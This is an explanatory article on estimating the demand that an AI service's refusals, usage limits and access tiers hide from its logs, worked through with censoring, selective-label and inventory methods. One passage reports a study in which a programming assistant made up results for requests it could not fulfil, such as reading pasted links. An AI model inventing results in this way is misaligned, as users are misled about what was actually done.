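# Estimating and correcting for the demand that an AI service's own refusals, rate limits and access tiers hide

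## What a gated log records and what it leaves out

Estimating hidden demand for an AI service means using the service's own records to work out what people would have asked of it if it had not turned some of them away. Companies such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude) can log the requests they receive and the answers they send. These logs are the obvious evidence for planning capacity, setting limits, tuning safety filters and training later models, but they give a skewed picture of demand because the company's own rules determined whom it served, how much and with which model.

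A *gate* is any rule by which a service declines, limits or withholds a response. *Latent demand* means the requests users would make if a stated gate were lifted and everything else stayed the same, and *unmet demand* is the part of it that the gate leaves unserved. The gate has to be stated because lifting only a monthly message limit gives a different number from lifting the safety filter as well. Latent demand also includes requests from people the provider would rather stop, so the same estimates are relevant to misuse.

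In late 2026, AI services restrict use mainly through three gates, which are usage limits, refusals and access tiers. The providers' own pages describe how these gates work but don't measure the demand behind them. Most of the theory about how such gates affect data comes from work on shops, lenders and hospitals.

### Usage limits

The simplest gate is a limit on the number of messages. In late 2026, a Standard seat on ChatGPT's Business plan includes 15 messages a month to the "Pro" models, and a Premium seat includes 50 a week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. A user who reaches the limit can wait for the reset, buy more messages with credits if the workspace allows it, or use something else.

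D is the number of messages a user would send in the month without the limit, and C is the limit. The log records min(D, C), the smaller of the two. If the limit is 15, a user who wanted 9 messages shows up as 9, but users who wanted 16 and 200 both show up as 15. Statisticians call this *censoring*, which means that a case is on record but its value is known only to be at or above some limit. The analyst still knows that the heavy user exists and wanted at least 15 messages.

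Real limits are more complicated than the formula. Work and Codex, ChatGPT's products for longer office and coding tasks, don't set the allowance as a number of messages. OpenAI estimates that a Plus subscriber can send between 5 and 45 messages to its GPT-6 Astra model in a five-hour window, depending on the task and settings, and a weekly limit may also apply. One user may therefore reach the limit after 6 messages and another after 40, and a log that records only message counts won't show that both reached the same limit.

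C also changes over time. OpenAI dropped the five-hour limit for Plus users of Codex and Work on July 13, 2026 and brought it back on August 25, as Notebookcheck reported. A Plus user who sent thirty Codex messages one afternoon in early August therefore faced a weekly limit but not the five-hour one, while a user who sent thirty in September may have been unable to send more. On December 1, TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* described a further change, a single allowance shared between ChatGPT and Codex that users might exhaust up to 40% faster. Some limits are removed for only one kind of request. In August OpenAI stopped capping text chats for free users but kept its limits on images, file uploads and voice, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats*. An analyst who wants to use min(D, C) needs a dated record of C for every plan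 and feature, and the request log may not contain one.

The formula fails for two kinds of user even when C is known. The first kind ration themselves. OpenAI shows users their remaining allowance and advises them to check it before a large task, so a careful user with a monthly limit of 15 might use only 12 despite wanting 20. The 12 in the log would then look like the user's full demand. The second kind pay to continue past the limit, which Anthropic allows on Claude's paid plans if the user has enabled usage credits. Their extra requests appear in the log, but they measure demand at the price of credits, and that demand will usually be lower than if the limit were simply lifted.

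### Refusals

In a refusal, the service receives the request, screens it and declines it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes what a developer receives when a safety classifier, a smaller automated system that checks for risky requests, stops the model. The developer gets a normal response marked "refusal", usually with a policy category such as "cyber" or "bio". The content is empty, or partial if the classifier stopped the model midway through an answer.

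The prompt survives in this case, at least for as long as the service retains it. What the log lacks is everything that would have followed: the answer, whether it helped, whether the user did any damage with it. This is the problem of *selective labels*, in which outcomes are observed only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. ("Label" is the machine-learning word for the outcome that a model learns to predict.)

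The refusal category is not a substitute for the missing outcome, because it records only the classifier's decision. Anthropic warns that benign work in security, the life sciences and machine learning can trigger the classifier. An analyst who counts every "bio" refusal as a dangerous request is assuming that the classifier was right every time.

A change to the gate can sharply change the number of blocks even when demand stays the same. Anthropic deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. On August 7, 2026, it announced a retrained classifier that cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its testing (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*). If the same people had kept asking the same questions, every 100 blocks before the update would have become about 15 after it, and anyone using blocks to measure interest in dangerous biology would have wrongly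 concluded that interest had dropped.

Many of these blocked users did get an answer, but from a weaker model. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The log then records the outcome of serving the request with a different model, which is little evidence of what Fable 5 would have done for a good user or a bad one. Fallbacks also make the count of refusals unreliable. When a developer has turned on Anthropic's server-side version, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, without the requested model being tried. No refusal is logged for those requests, so one recorded refusal may represent ten follow-up questions that never reached the requested model. The usage data do contain a trace of these requests, but an analyst has to know to look for it.

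The gates also affect each other. A refused request still counts against the user's rate limit, C, so someone whose harmless prompts keep tripping the filter gets fewer real answers before reaching it. If the fallback model is over its own rate limit, the API returns the original refusal, so the refusal in the log results from both the safety filter and the rate limit.

A log may not show every gate. In June 2026 Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make visible a Fable 5 safeguard on the development of frontier language models, and apologised for having made "the wrong tradeoff". Until then the safeguard could limit an answer without notifying the user. A request limited this way can appear in a log as served unless the provider also recorded the intervention, and the user's next move, such as giving up or rewording, will look like a reaction to an ordinary poor answer.

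### Access tiers

An access tier withholds a model or feature from everyone outside some group. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is the general release, with safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, while Mythos goes only to organisations and researchers that pass a vetting programme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules for security work, updated on October 6, 2026. Individuals can apply only for the lowest of three access levels, and free-plan users cannot apply at all. An in-house team that wants to use Claude for authorised attacks on its employer's systems must attest to outbound network controls and background checks on staff, among other things, and provide proof of its security programme.

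An application leaves a record, but a competent tester who reads the list of requirements and closes the page leaves none. Neither does a free user, nor a firm that wants to sell a security product in which customers prompt the model directly, since Anthropic does not yet take applications for such products. This is *truncation*, where a case leaves no record at all, so even the number of such cases is unknown. Anthropic says reviews for the middle level are running past their two-week target because of high demand, but that delay reflects only demand from people who applied.

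Insurance is the classic example of the difference between truncation and censoring. Suppose a policy has a deductible of $500 and pays out at most $100,000. The insurer records a loss of $300,000 as a claim at the maximum, so the loss is censored. A policyholder with a $200 loss has no reason to file a claim, so the insurer has no record of the loss and it is truncated.

Ordinary subscription plans also work as tiers. ChatGPT Plus does not include GPT-6 Pro in its chat product, so every Plus subscriber's log shows zero Pro messages there. This is min(D, C) with C = 0. The number of subscribers is known, but their logs would show the same zeros whether all of them wanted Pro or none did.

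Refusals also cause truncation once people learn to expect them. In August Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 still fell back to a weaker model for virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it was not yet usable for professional biology research. A toxicologist who read that had little reason to try it. Every refusal log omits such people, and probably more of them the longer a strict filter has been in place and the better known it is.

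### What more data would not settle

Collecting more data of the same kind would help only if the quantity sought is *identified*, meaning that unlimited data of that kind would determine its value.

Suppose 100 Standard seats have the limit of 15 Pro messages a month and, for simplicity, nobody rations messages or buys credits. Sixty users send fewer than 15 messages each, for a total of 300, and the other forty stop at 15 each, for a total of 600, so the log records 900 messages. If each of the forty wanted 20 messages, latent demand was 300 + 800 = 1,100 and unmet demand was 200. If each wanted 60, latent demand was 300 + 2,400 = 2,700 and unmet demand was 1,800. The log is identical in both cases. Logs from a million seats in the same proportions would give a very precise estimate of the share of users who reach the limit, 40%, but still wouldn't show which case was true.

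The log gives a lower bound of 9 messages per user on mean demand but no upper bound, so the mean is not identified. The log does show that 40% of users want at least 15 messages. It also identifies median demand, because more than half of the users chose to stop before reaching the limit. Learning more about demand above 15 messages requires either different data, such as logs from a period with a higher limit, or an assumption about how that demand is distributed.

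A log of refusals doesn't show what would have happened if the refused requests had been served. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), a statistical paper on comparing algorithms with human decision-makers such as judges, addresses a similar gap. In the cases it studies, if the decision-maker could see something that the record omits, the data only narrow the estimate to a range. A single value requires that the decision be unrelated to the outcome among cases with similar recorded features. It also requires *overlap*, meaning that similar requests are sometimes served and sometimes not. A filter that refuses everything above a fixed risk score fails the overlap condition by design, since there are no served requests above the threshold to learn from.

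### Where the ideas come from

"Estimation of Relationships for Limited Dependent Variables", by the economist James Tobin (*Econometrica*, Volume 26, Issue 1, January 1958), examines household spending on durable goods. Amemiya's *Tobit Models* credits it as the first model of its kind in economics. Spending cannot fall below zero, so a family on the verge of buying a car and a family that would never want one both enter the data as $0. Fitting an ordinary regression line to such figures gives estimates that stay wrong however large the sample. Tobin's method instead uses the probability of being at or beyond the limit for each household at the limit, and the likelihood of the exact figure for every other household. A usage limit creates the same problem, except that the identical values pile up at the top of the range instead of the bottom.

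Retail sales are also a censored measure of demand, because "a retailer cannot sell more than it has in stock" (Mersereau, 2015). An early paper in inventory research, *Predicting Demand from Sales Data in the Presence of Stockouts*, found that the resulting bias in forecasts depends on how often the shop runs out, how variable demand is, and how closely demand in one period follows demand in the last. Mersereau adds a difficulty that users of Codex would recognise: firms often do not know how much stock they have, so they cannot be sure which sales figures were limited by it. Customers also often buy another product when the one they want is sold out. In *Estimation of Consumer Demand with Stock-Out Based Substitution*, a study of vending machines, sales of the sold-out item understate demand for it, while sales of the substitutes overstate demand for them. Fallbacks similarly inflate the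 apparent demand for the model that receives them, because part of its traffic was meant for the model that declined.

In the lender's version of the problem, the missing data are outcomes rather than quantities. A bank sees every applicant's details but learns who repays only among those it approved. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same pattern in admissions and in bail, where a court learns about reoffending only from defendants it released. Medical researchers identified the problem decades earlier and called it verification bias. It arises because doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients who already look ill. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces that work to Begg and Greenes in 1983 and the machine-learning formulation to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017. Terms still vary, and *Generalization Error Bounds for Learning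 under Censored Feedback* (2024) treats "censored feedback" as another name for selective labels, although the lender doesn't observe the missing repayments and doesn't know them to exceed any limit.

### Serving users and judging misuse

Let R be the number of refusals in a month, L the number that came from legitimate users and M the number that were attempts at misuse. The log gives only R. Since R = L + M, a team that estimates wrongful refusals is also estimating attempted misuse, and undercounting the first overcounts the second by the same amount. The prompts help to separate the two, but they help least in the cases that matter most. Anthropic points out that growing a dangerous pathogen can be a step towards a vaccine, and that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. The prompts may also be unavailable later, since Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos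 models for 30 days by default.

Usage limits also mix legitimate users with misusers. OpenAI's terms forbid extracting data from ChatGPT by automated means, but an account that does this until it reaches its limit produces the same count as an engineer who reaches the limit through legitimate work. Access tiers hide both groups, including security researchers put off by the paperwork and criminals who would not have passed the checks. Some misuse is also hidden among the answered requests, because a harmful request that the classifier lets through looks like any other until somebody examines it. M therefore counts only the attempted misuse that the filter caught.

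## Choosing the quantity to estimate and checking that the log supports it

"Unmet demand" can mean several things, and the choice of definition can change the estimate severalfold. The analyst has to decide whether to imagine the restriction lifted for one user or for everybody, what the extra use would cost, what to count, and whether to include requests that the service should refuse. Each choice requires different information from the log.

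### One limit, several answers

In the earlier example of 100 Business seats with 15 Pro messages a month, 40 users stop at the limit. Suppose 39 of them are employees who would each have sent 10 more messages if the limit had been removed for that person alone, at no charge. The fortieth account runs a script that extracts text from ChatGPT, against OpenAI's terms, and would have sent 410 more under the same conditions. These numbers are hypothetical, and the log would not reveal them.

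| Definition | Unmet demand |
|---|---|
| Free messages, all forty accounts, limit lifted for one user at a time | 800 messages |
| The same, without the script | 390 messages |
| Without the script, limit lifted for every customer at once | 312 messages |
| Without the script, at the price of credits | 156 messages |
| Without the script, counted in tasks | 78 tasks |
| Without the script, counted in people | 39 people |

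Leaving out the script halves the number of messages but removes only one person in forty. A mistake about one heavy account can therefore badly distort a count of messages while hardly changing a count of people.

The third row assumes that replies slow down when every customer gets unlimited use, so each employee sends 8 extra messages instead of 10. This figure is not strictly unmet demand as defined earlier, because the speed of the service has changed along with the gate, but it is still the one a capacity planner wants. Another discrepancy arises when an employee who has run out of messages asks a colleague with some to spare to run a prompt. The log credits the prompt to the colleague, so adding up the one-user answers counts it as unmet demand even though it was answered.

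The fourth row depends on the assumption that each employee would buy 4 more messages if the workspace sold credits, and the fifth on the assumption that the ten free messages would have made up two tasks.

Demand also looks different when it is counted in tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compared work-related conversations in Claude's chat product and in Cowork, its product for longer office tasks. Conversations about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. At those ratios, if 18 of the 78 tasks were apps and the other 60 were explanations, the apps would be 23% of the tasks but over 80% of the tokens.

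Unmet demand also depends on the period over which it is measured. A Plus user who reaches a five-hour limit at 3 p.m. and finishes the job at 6 p.m., after the reset, has unmet demand that afternoon but none for the day as a whole.

The script was easy to exclude because the terms forbid it. Refusals are harder to sort. The Scientist's *Early Verdicts on Claude Science* quotes a user named Francis, whose team had some prompts on herpesviruses and brain tumours refused by Anthropic's research toolkit. Francis said the work had nothing to do with biosecurity. If the analyst accepts that description, these refusals count as unmet legitimate demand. If the test is whether Anthropic's policy allows an answer, someone has to read the prompts to decide. The analyst should write the rule down before counting, because a rule chosen afterwards could be picked to give a preferred total.

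### Some decisions need less than the total

Suppose a provider reserves a fixed amount of computing capacity for each seat, and idle capacity for one message costs as much as missing capacity for one message. The cheapest reserve is then the median demand, because at that level one more message of capacity is as likely to be wasted as used. The log already identifies the median, but it does not identify the cost of the shortages, which depends on how many more messages the forty users at the limit would have sent.

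*Information Limits of Multistage Inventory Control* (Qin, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2026) proves a more general result for shops that restock over several periods. Sales records capped by stock can be enough to learn the best restocking rule even when no number of them would reveal the rule's cost. The proof requires records that reach high enough and limits that do not depend on the demand being measured. AI services usually also need to know total demand, because they pool capacity across users, and the records of the forty capped users do not determine that total.

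### The fields a log needs

| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The limit in force for that user, in its own units | A count of 15 could be everything the user wanted or the point where the service stopped the user |
| Whether the user reached it | Where the allowance depends on the size of each task, message counts do not show who ran out |
| When the user reached it | A user who ran out on day 3 looks the same as one who ran out on day 30 |
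| A link from each retry to the first attempt | Five refused wordings of one question count as five unmet needs, even if a sixth wording got an answer |
| The gate's score for the request | The analyst cannot compare requests just below the threshold with those just above it, or check for overlap |
| The gate's version | A stricter filter looks like a rise in dangerous requests |
| The layer that refused, the model or an outer filter | The model's own refusals can pass for answers, and engineers may adjust the wrong layer |

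The first two fields come from inventory research. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (Chen, Jin and Qin, 2026) models a record that holds the sales, the stock limit and whether demand stayed below that limit. It treats demand as censored whenever sales equal stock, even when demand exactly equaled stock and no customer was turned away.

An AI service can sometimes learn more than a shop can about demand beyond a limit. If a user with a 15-message limit tries to send a sixteenth message and the service logs the blocked attempt, the analyst knows that demand was above 15 rather than exactly 15. If the interface disables the send button instead, there may be nothing to log.

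Recording the layer is hard because, although an outer filter can attach a code to its refusals, a model can also decline in ordinary prose or give a reply that looks like an answer but isn't one. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for such replies in WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The assistant could not browse the web, run code or open files, but users still asked it to, for instance by pasting a link for it to read. Out of 11,429 conversations about Python programming, the researchers found 450 with at least one request that presupposed a missing ability. The assistant explicitly refused in only a minority of these, and in some of the others it made up a result. Among the most common kinds of request, explicit refusals were rarest where a result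 was easiest to make up.

These users' requests failed because the assistant lacked a capability, not because a gate blocked them, so they are not unmet demand in the sense used here. Current assistants can often browse and run code, so the old frequencies are a poor estimate of how often such failures happen now. A service that logs every non-empty reply as "served" will still miss these failures, along with answers that a safeguard weakened without telling the user.

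### Finding the limit that stopped the user

Chen and colleagues require a firm to check that its stated capacity is the effective limit before using it in the calculation. Suppose a user on an AI service's Plus plan has 45 messages left in the five-hour allowance but only 8 under the weekly limit. The user sends 8 and has to stop. An analyst who enters 45 as the limit, C, will treat the user's demand as exactly 8, when the log supports only "at least 8". C should be the smallest allowance remaining under any of the limits that apply, because a larger value lowers the estimate of demand.

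Assuming that a limit applied when it didn't pushes the estimate of hidden demand up. For example, OpenAI suspended the five-hour limit on Codex for part of the summer of 2026. An analyst who assumed the limit still applied would treat some users who had finished their work as if the service had cut them off.

The counts can be used to check the supposed limit in two ways. Users who go past it without buying credits were not subject to it, and a cluster of users stopping at some lower number suggests that another limit applied to them. A record made each time the gate blocks someone, showing which rule applied and how much allowance was left, is better than either check. Even a correct C is not enough to estimate the demand above it if the provider set the limit using a forecast missing from the log.

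### What OpenAI's usage studies count

Researchers outside the companies rarely see such logs, so they rely on published studies of use. The best-known study of ChatGPT, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), used an automated system to sort a representative sample of consumer conversations by topic. The analysis covered 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

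The sampling rule appears in OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, the guide to a later, regularly updated dataset called Signals. The 2025 study sampled conversations uniformly and then picked a random message from each, while Signals samples messages uniformly. The difference is large for heavy users. If nine conversations about recipes have 2 messages each and one about coding has 40, coding makes up 10% of use under the first rule and 69% (40 of 58 messages) under the second. Long sessions are more likely to reach a message limit, so the first rule gives less weight to the people whose demand a limit cuts short.

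Signals now covers July 2024 to September 2026, but OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) includes only Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts and leaves out Codex. It therefore can't be used to measure the demand that Codex limits hide. The guide for the data up to December 2025 lists further exclusions: users who opted out of model training, users who gave an age under 18, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts. Leaving out banned accounts probably removes a good deal of attempted misuse.

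The remaining data describe the mix of use. The data dictionary OpenAI supplied with the first release lists columns for month, plan, topic and country, among others, but none for refusals or limits. If refused prompts stay in the sample, they count the same as answered ones, and a user who rewords a blocked question five times makes its topic look more popular.

Nearly all the figures are shares, which can change even when demand doesn't. If people want to send 40 messages about coding and 60 about writing, and a limit cuts the coding messages to 20, the share about writing rises from 60% to 75% although the number of writing messages stays at 60. Comparing plans doesn't isolate the effect of their limits, because people who need more usage choose plans with higher limits.

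People who give up on the service drop out of its usage data. The user shares in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* cover adults active in the seven days before each month begins, so the summer figures exclude anyone who left in the spring because of a refusal or a limit.

### What Anthropic's studies count

The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index samples Claude conversations from every day, whereas earlier editions used seven-day samples. It covers chat, Cowork, Claude Code and requests made directly through Anthropic's API. Daily sampling makes short surges visible. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The index does not show how many people ran out of messages that day before finishing their tax returns.

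Anthropic also reports that 93% of chat and Cowork conversations produced an "artifact", its term for the main output, such as a document, code or an explanation. The other 7% doesn't measure unmet demand, because a friendly chat may need no output and an explanation of why Claude won't help could count as an artifact.

A survey linked to the index could in principle measure what people wanted and did not get, but its published results cover jobs, skills and expectations. The linked sample of about 9,700 people also excludes anyone with fewer than five sessions in a window of a few weeks. This exclusion reduces noise in measuring how people use Claude, but it also removes people who tried Claude, were refused and left.

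A later Anthropic study of research use comes closer to comparing use with need. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the Claude sessions in the study, but the scientists surveyed considered generating ideas and gathering data more important to their results, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Gates might explain part of that gap, but so might a belief that Claude is better at analysis than at ideas, and we can't separate the two explanations using session counts.

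### Limits set by privacy and retention

The strongest evidence would come from following individual users from a refusal to whatever they did next, but privacy protections tend to prevent this. Signals separates messages from accounts before classifying them, and adds random noise to the published figures so that they reveal very little about any one message. Both steps are reasonable, but they leave outsiders unable to link a retry to the first attempt.

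Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a more flexible arrangement. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each wrote questions that Claude answered about roughly 250,000 conversations. The groups saw only the resulting categories and their sizes. Early results from Oxford link refusals and disagreement by Claude to users pushing back within the same conversation, so the method can detect some frustrated demand. It cannot show whether those users came back the next day, because each study draws its own sample and does not follow people over time.

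Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adds details that affect estimates of unmet demand made this way. The studies left out Team, Enterprise and API customers. The system drops any category with too few users, which could hide a small profession that a filter affects heavily, such as toxicologists. Anthropic also withheld categories describing how users got around its safeguards, although it shared most of what users had attempted. Claude will name a problem, however trivial, if a question requires one for every conversation, so a question such as "Which need went unmet?" must allow the answer "none".

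For a team inside the company, the main constraint is how long the company keeps prompts. Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default, so a team that has a better classifier in August may be unable to run it on prompts that the old one refused in June. Before the text is deleted, the team can compute scores, retry links and refusal categories, and it can keep those for longer if its privacy commitments allow. After deletion, it cannot check the prompts for a category that nobody had thought of.

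## Estimating demand above a rate limit

When a log records which limit applied to each user and whether the user reached it, an analyst can estimate how many more requests the capped users wanted. The simplest approach treats recorded use as demand, without a model. The product-limit estimator, which comes from medicine, works if the limits are unrelated to how much people need. The Tobit likelihood from economics and the "unconstraining" methods used by airlines also require an assumption about the shape of the unobserved demand.

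In an invented example, an AI service randomly limits 100 user-days (one user's requests on one day) to 10 requests each and another 100 to 20 each.

| Requests recorded | User-days with a limit of 10 | User-days with a limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 30 | 30 |
| About 7 | 30 | 30 |
| 10, stopped by the limit | 40 | none |
| About 12 | none | 16 |
| About 17 | none | 12 |
| 20, stopped by the limit | none | 12 |

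### Recorded use taken as demand

Under the limit of 10, recorded use averages (30 × 2 + 30 × 7 + 40 × 10) / 100 = 6.70 requests. Under the limit of 20 it averages (30 × 2 + 30 × 7 + 16 × 12 + 12 × 17 + 12 × 20) / 100 = 9.06. The average over all 200 user-days is 7.88.

Users were assigned to the two limits at random, so demand should be about the same in both groups. Recorded use is nevertheless 35% higher in the group with the higher limit, which is a clear sign that recorded use understates demand. A cluster of users stopping exactly at the limit is another sign. Recorded use is still the right figure if almost nobody reaches the limit, or if the goal is to predict how many requests the service will have to answer next month under the same limits.

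Some analysts drop the capped records instead. In the example, this leaves 148 user-days with an average of 6.32, a worse estimate than the uncorrected average, because the capped users are the ones with the highest demand. Dropping records is safer when the interruption had nothing to do with demand, such as an outage that cut everyone off at a random time.

### The product-limit estimator

Medical researchers use the product-limit estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, to estimate survival when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. For a rate limit, the number of requests replaces time. At each number of requests, the analyst calculates what share of the user-days observed to reach that number went beyond it, then multiplies these shares together.

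| Level | User-days observed to reach it | Stopped there by choice | Share going further | Estimated share wanting more than this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 60 | 140/200 = 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 140 | 60 | 80/140 = 0.571 | 0.70 × 0.571 = 0.40 |
| 12 | 40 | 16 | 24/40 = 0.60 | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 |
| 17 | 24 | 12 | 12/24 = 0.50 | 0.24 × 0.50 = 0.12 |

Eighty user-days went beyond 7, but only 40 appear in the row for 12 because the other 40 had the limit of 10. The estimator drops those 40 from the calculation at 10, without counting their demand as ending there.

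The last column gives the average. Everyone wanted the first 2 requests, 70% wanted each of the next 5, 40% each of the 5 after that, and so on up to 20:

2 × 1 + 5 × 0.70 + 5 × 0.40 + 5 × 0.24 + 3 × 0.12 = 2 + 3.5 + 2 + 1.2 + 0.36 = 9.06

The average of 9.06 requests is a minimum because it counts the last 12% as wanting exactly 20. If they wanted 40, the average would be 9.06 + 0.12 × 20 = 11.46. We can't tell from the records how many they wanted, since no user-day had a limit above 20.

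*The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (Hssaine and Sinclair, 2024), a study of how to use limited sales records to decide how much stock to order, describes the estimator as moving the weight of censored records onto uncensored ones. In the example, the weight of the 40 user-days that stopped at 10 moves to the 40 that the service observed going beyond 10, so each of those counts twice. The result is again 9.06.

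It also equals the average of the group with the limit of 20, because the example makes the two groups identical below 10. Real groups would differ by chance, and pooling them gives steadier estimates for the lower levels. Hssaine and Sinclair based their main ordering rule only on records from the highest stock level, which keeps its estimates unbiased. A variant using all the records sometimes did much better in their experiments, when past stock had been high enough to reveal the best order.

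Pooling doesn't help at the top of the range, because a record gives information only about demand below the limit that produced it. Han, Fan and colleagues (2026) make this point about shops in *Towards Optimal Inventory Control under Censored Demand*. In the example, 200 user-days show whether people wanted more than 7 requests, but only 100 show whether they wanted more than 12. The usual 95% range for the share wanting more than 17 runs from about 6% to 18%, and it would be wider if the same few people accounted for many of the user-days.

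The estimator works best when the service has used several limits and wants to choose one within that range. If it set a limit of 15 for everybody, the same sum, stopped at 15, would give 2 + 3.5 + 2 + 3 × 0.24 = 8.22 requests per user-day. Moving everyone from 10 to 15 would add about 1.5 requests per user-day, and this figure doesn't depend on what the last 12% wanted.

Pooling users with different limits goes wrong when the limits are related to need. Heavy users tend to choose plans with higher limits, so users cut off at 10 requests on a cheap plan probably wanted fewer than those who went past 10 on an expensive one. Comparing the plans' usage below the lower limit can reveal the problem. If 30% of cheap-plan users stop at 2 requests but only 15% of expensive-plan users do, the groups are too different to pool. Analysing each plan separately avoids the false comparison, but each plan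 often has only one limit, which leaves no information about demand above it.

Failing to record who hit the limit may be less serious. In *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026) compared rules for ordering stock by their worst-case excess cost. A rule that used only sales and stock levels performed almost exactly as well as one based on the product-limit estimator, which also requires a record of when the shop ran out.

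### The Tobit likelihood

Tobin's method for household spending, turned upside down, suits a cap on requests. It assumes that the demand of user-day i equals a prediction βᵀxᵢ plus random variation that follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with standard deviation σ. Here xᵢ holds known facts such as the day of the week or the user's profession, and β holds the weight of each fact. Gammelli, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Latent Demand of Shared Mobility through Censored Gaussian Processes*, write out the likelihood for an upper limit. In the notation used here it is:

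L(β, σ) = ∏ᵢ [ (1/σ) φ((yᵢ − βᵀxᵢ)/σ) ]^(1 − lᵢ) × [ 1 − Φ((Cᵢ − βᵀxᵢ)/σ) ]^(lᵢ)

In this formula, yᵢ is recorded use, Cᵢ is the limit, and lᵢ is 1 if the limit stopped the user and 0 otherwise. φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. A day when the user chose to stop at 7 contributes the height of the curve at 7. A day when a limit of 10 stopped the user contributes the whole area above 10, which is the probability of wanting at least 10. The analyst then finds the β and σ that maximize L.

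With no facts about the users, βᵀxᵢ is a single average. Fitting the model to the 200 user-days gives an average of 8.99 and a standard deviation of 6.43. That average is too low, since the product-limit estimate was at least 9.06 even with the last 12% counted as wanting only 20 requests. The model fits poorly because the normal curve is symmetrical, but a few people in the example want far more than everyone else. The fitted curve puts 8% of user-days below zero requests, which is impossible, and only 4% above 20, when 12% of the user-days with that limit reached it.

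The analyst can use the same method with a different curve. For an exponential curve, which has many light users and a long tail of heavy ones, the best estimate of the average is total recorded use divided by the number of uncapped user-days, or 1,576 / 148 = 10.65. This curve puts 15% of user-days above 20, much closer to the 12% observed. A curve designed for counts, such as the Poisson, is not necessarily better. *InvEvolve* (2026), a paper on writing inventory rules with language models, used a censored Poisson model to reconstruct grocery demand, but a Poisson curve with an average of 9 would put only about 0.1% of the example's user-days at 20 or more.

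The normal and exponential estimates differ by 1.66 requests per user-day only because they assume different curves. The Tobit approach is still the better choice when demand depends strongly on things the provider knows, or when someone needs a single forecast and can defend the curve. Its failures are easy to miss because it always produces a number, even if every user had the same limit. Analysts can check the fit by comparing the fitted shares with the observed ones at every level below the highest limit, but a good match there is only weak evidence about the curve above that limit.

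### How airlines fill in missing bookings

Airlines have the same problem with their cheapest tickets, because they sell only a limited number at the lowest fare. The industry calls the repair *unconstraining*. Price, Fowkes and Hopman (2017), in *Gaussian Processes for Demand Unconstraining*, describe expectation-maximisation (EM) as perhaps the most widely used method. It alternates between two steps:

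1. Replace each capped record with the average demand above its limit, according to the current curve. For a normal curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, this is μ + σφ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)), where z = (C − μ)/σ.
2. Recalculate μ and σ from the completed records, allowing for the uncertainty in the replaced values.

In the example, the uncapped records give a starting average of 6.32 and a standard deviation of 4.53. The first pass raises each record capped at 10 to 12.6 and each record capped at 20 to 21.3, which lifts the overall average to 8.47. After more passes, the replaced values settle at 14.8 and 22.6, and the average settles at 8.99. Tobit gives the same answer because EM maximizes the same likelihood.

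EM therefore has the same weakness, although its filled-in values provide another way to detect it. EM estimates that users stopped by the limit of 10 wanted 14.8 on average. In the group with the limit of 20, users who went beyond 10 averaged 15.9, and even that understates their demand because the limit of 20 stopped some of them.

EM is attractive because it produces a completed value for every capped record, which an analyst can feed into an ordinary forecasting system. Those individual values can be very inaccurate even when their average is accurate. Price and colleagues generated 90 booking histories of 140 days each and hid the last 20 days of half of them. On histories where bookings sped up towards departure, EM got the overall average within 0.3%, but it missed the total for a typical hidden flight by about 58 bookings because it gave all 45 flights nearly the same total. When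 a limit is far below typical demand, knowing that demand exceeded it adds almost no information, so step 1 returns the overall average.

Their own method extended each flight's booking trend from before the cut-off and reduced the typical error to about 31 bookings. An AI service could likewise extend a user's pace from before the limit, but someone who knows the allowance is about to run out may rush or slow down. EM's errors for individual users are acceptable when a provider is planning total capacity, as long as they cancel out, but not when it is deciding which customers to offer a larger plan.

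### Retries and abandonment

The estimators treat each request as a separate need, which is roughly true of shop sales. But an AI user who gets an error message may send the same request five more times. Call centres have the same problem, and *On the estimation of the true demand in call centers with redials* (Ding, Koole and van der Mei, 2015) divides calls into three kinds. Fresh calls are first attempts, redials follow a call that the customer abandoned while waiting, and reconnects follow a call that an agent answered.

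In one simulation of a call centre, about 3,700 fresh calls, meaning calls that aren't repeat attempts, arrive in a day. Half of the callers who hang up before getting an answer call again, as do a fifth of those who get one. With 20 agents, the centre receives 5,669 calls, and callers abandon 49% of them. With 40 agents, it receives 4,628, although the number of fresh calls has barely changed. A manager who treats the 5,669 calls as separate callers will hire too many agents. Counting only answered calls underestimates demand, because 20 agents answer about 2,890 calls, far fewer than the number of fresh calls.

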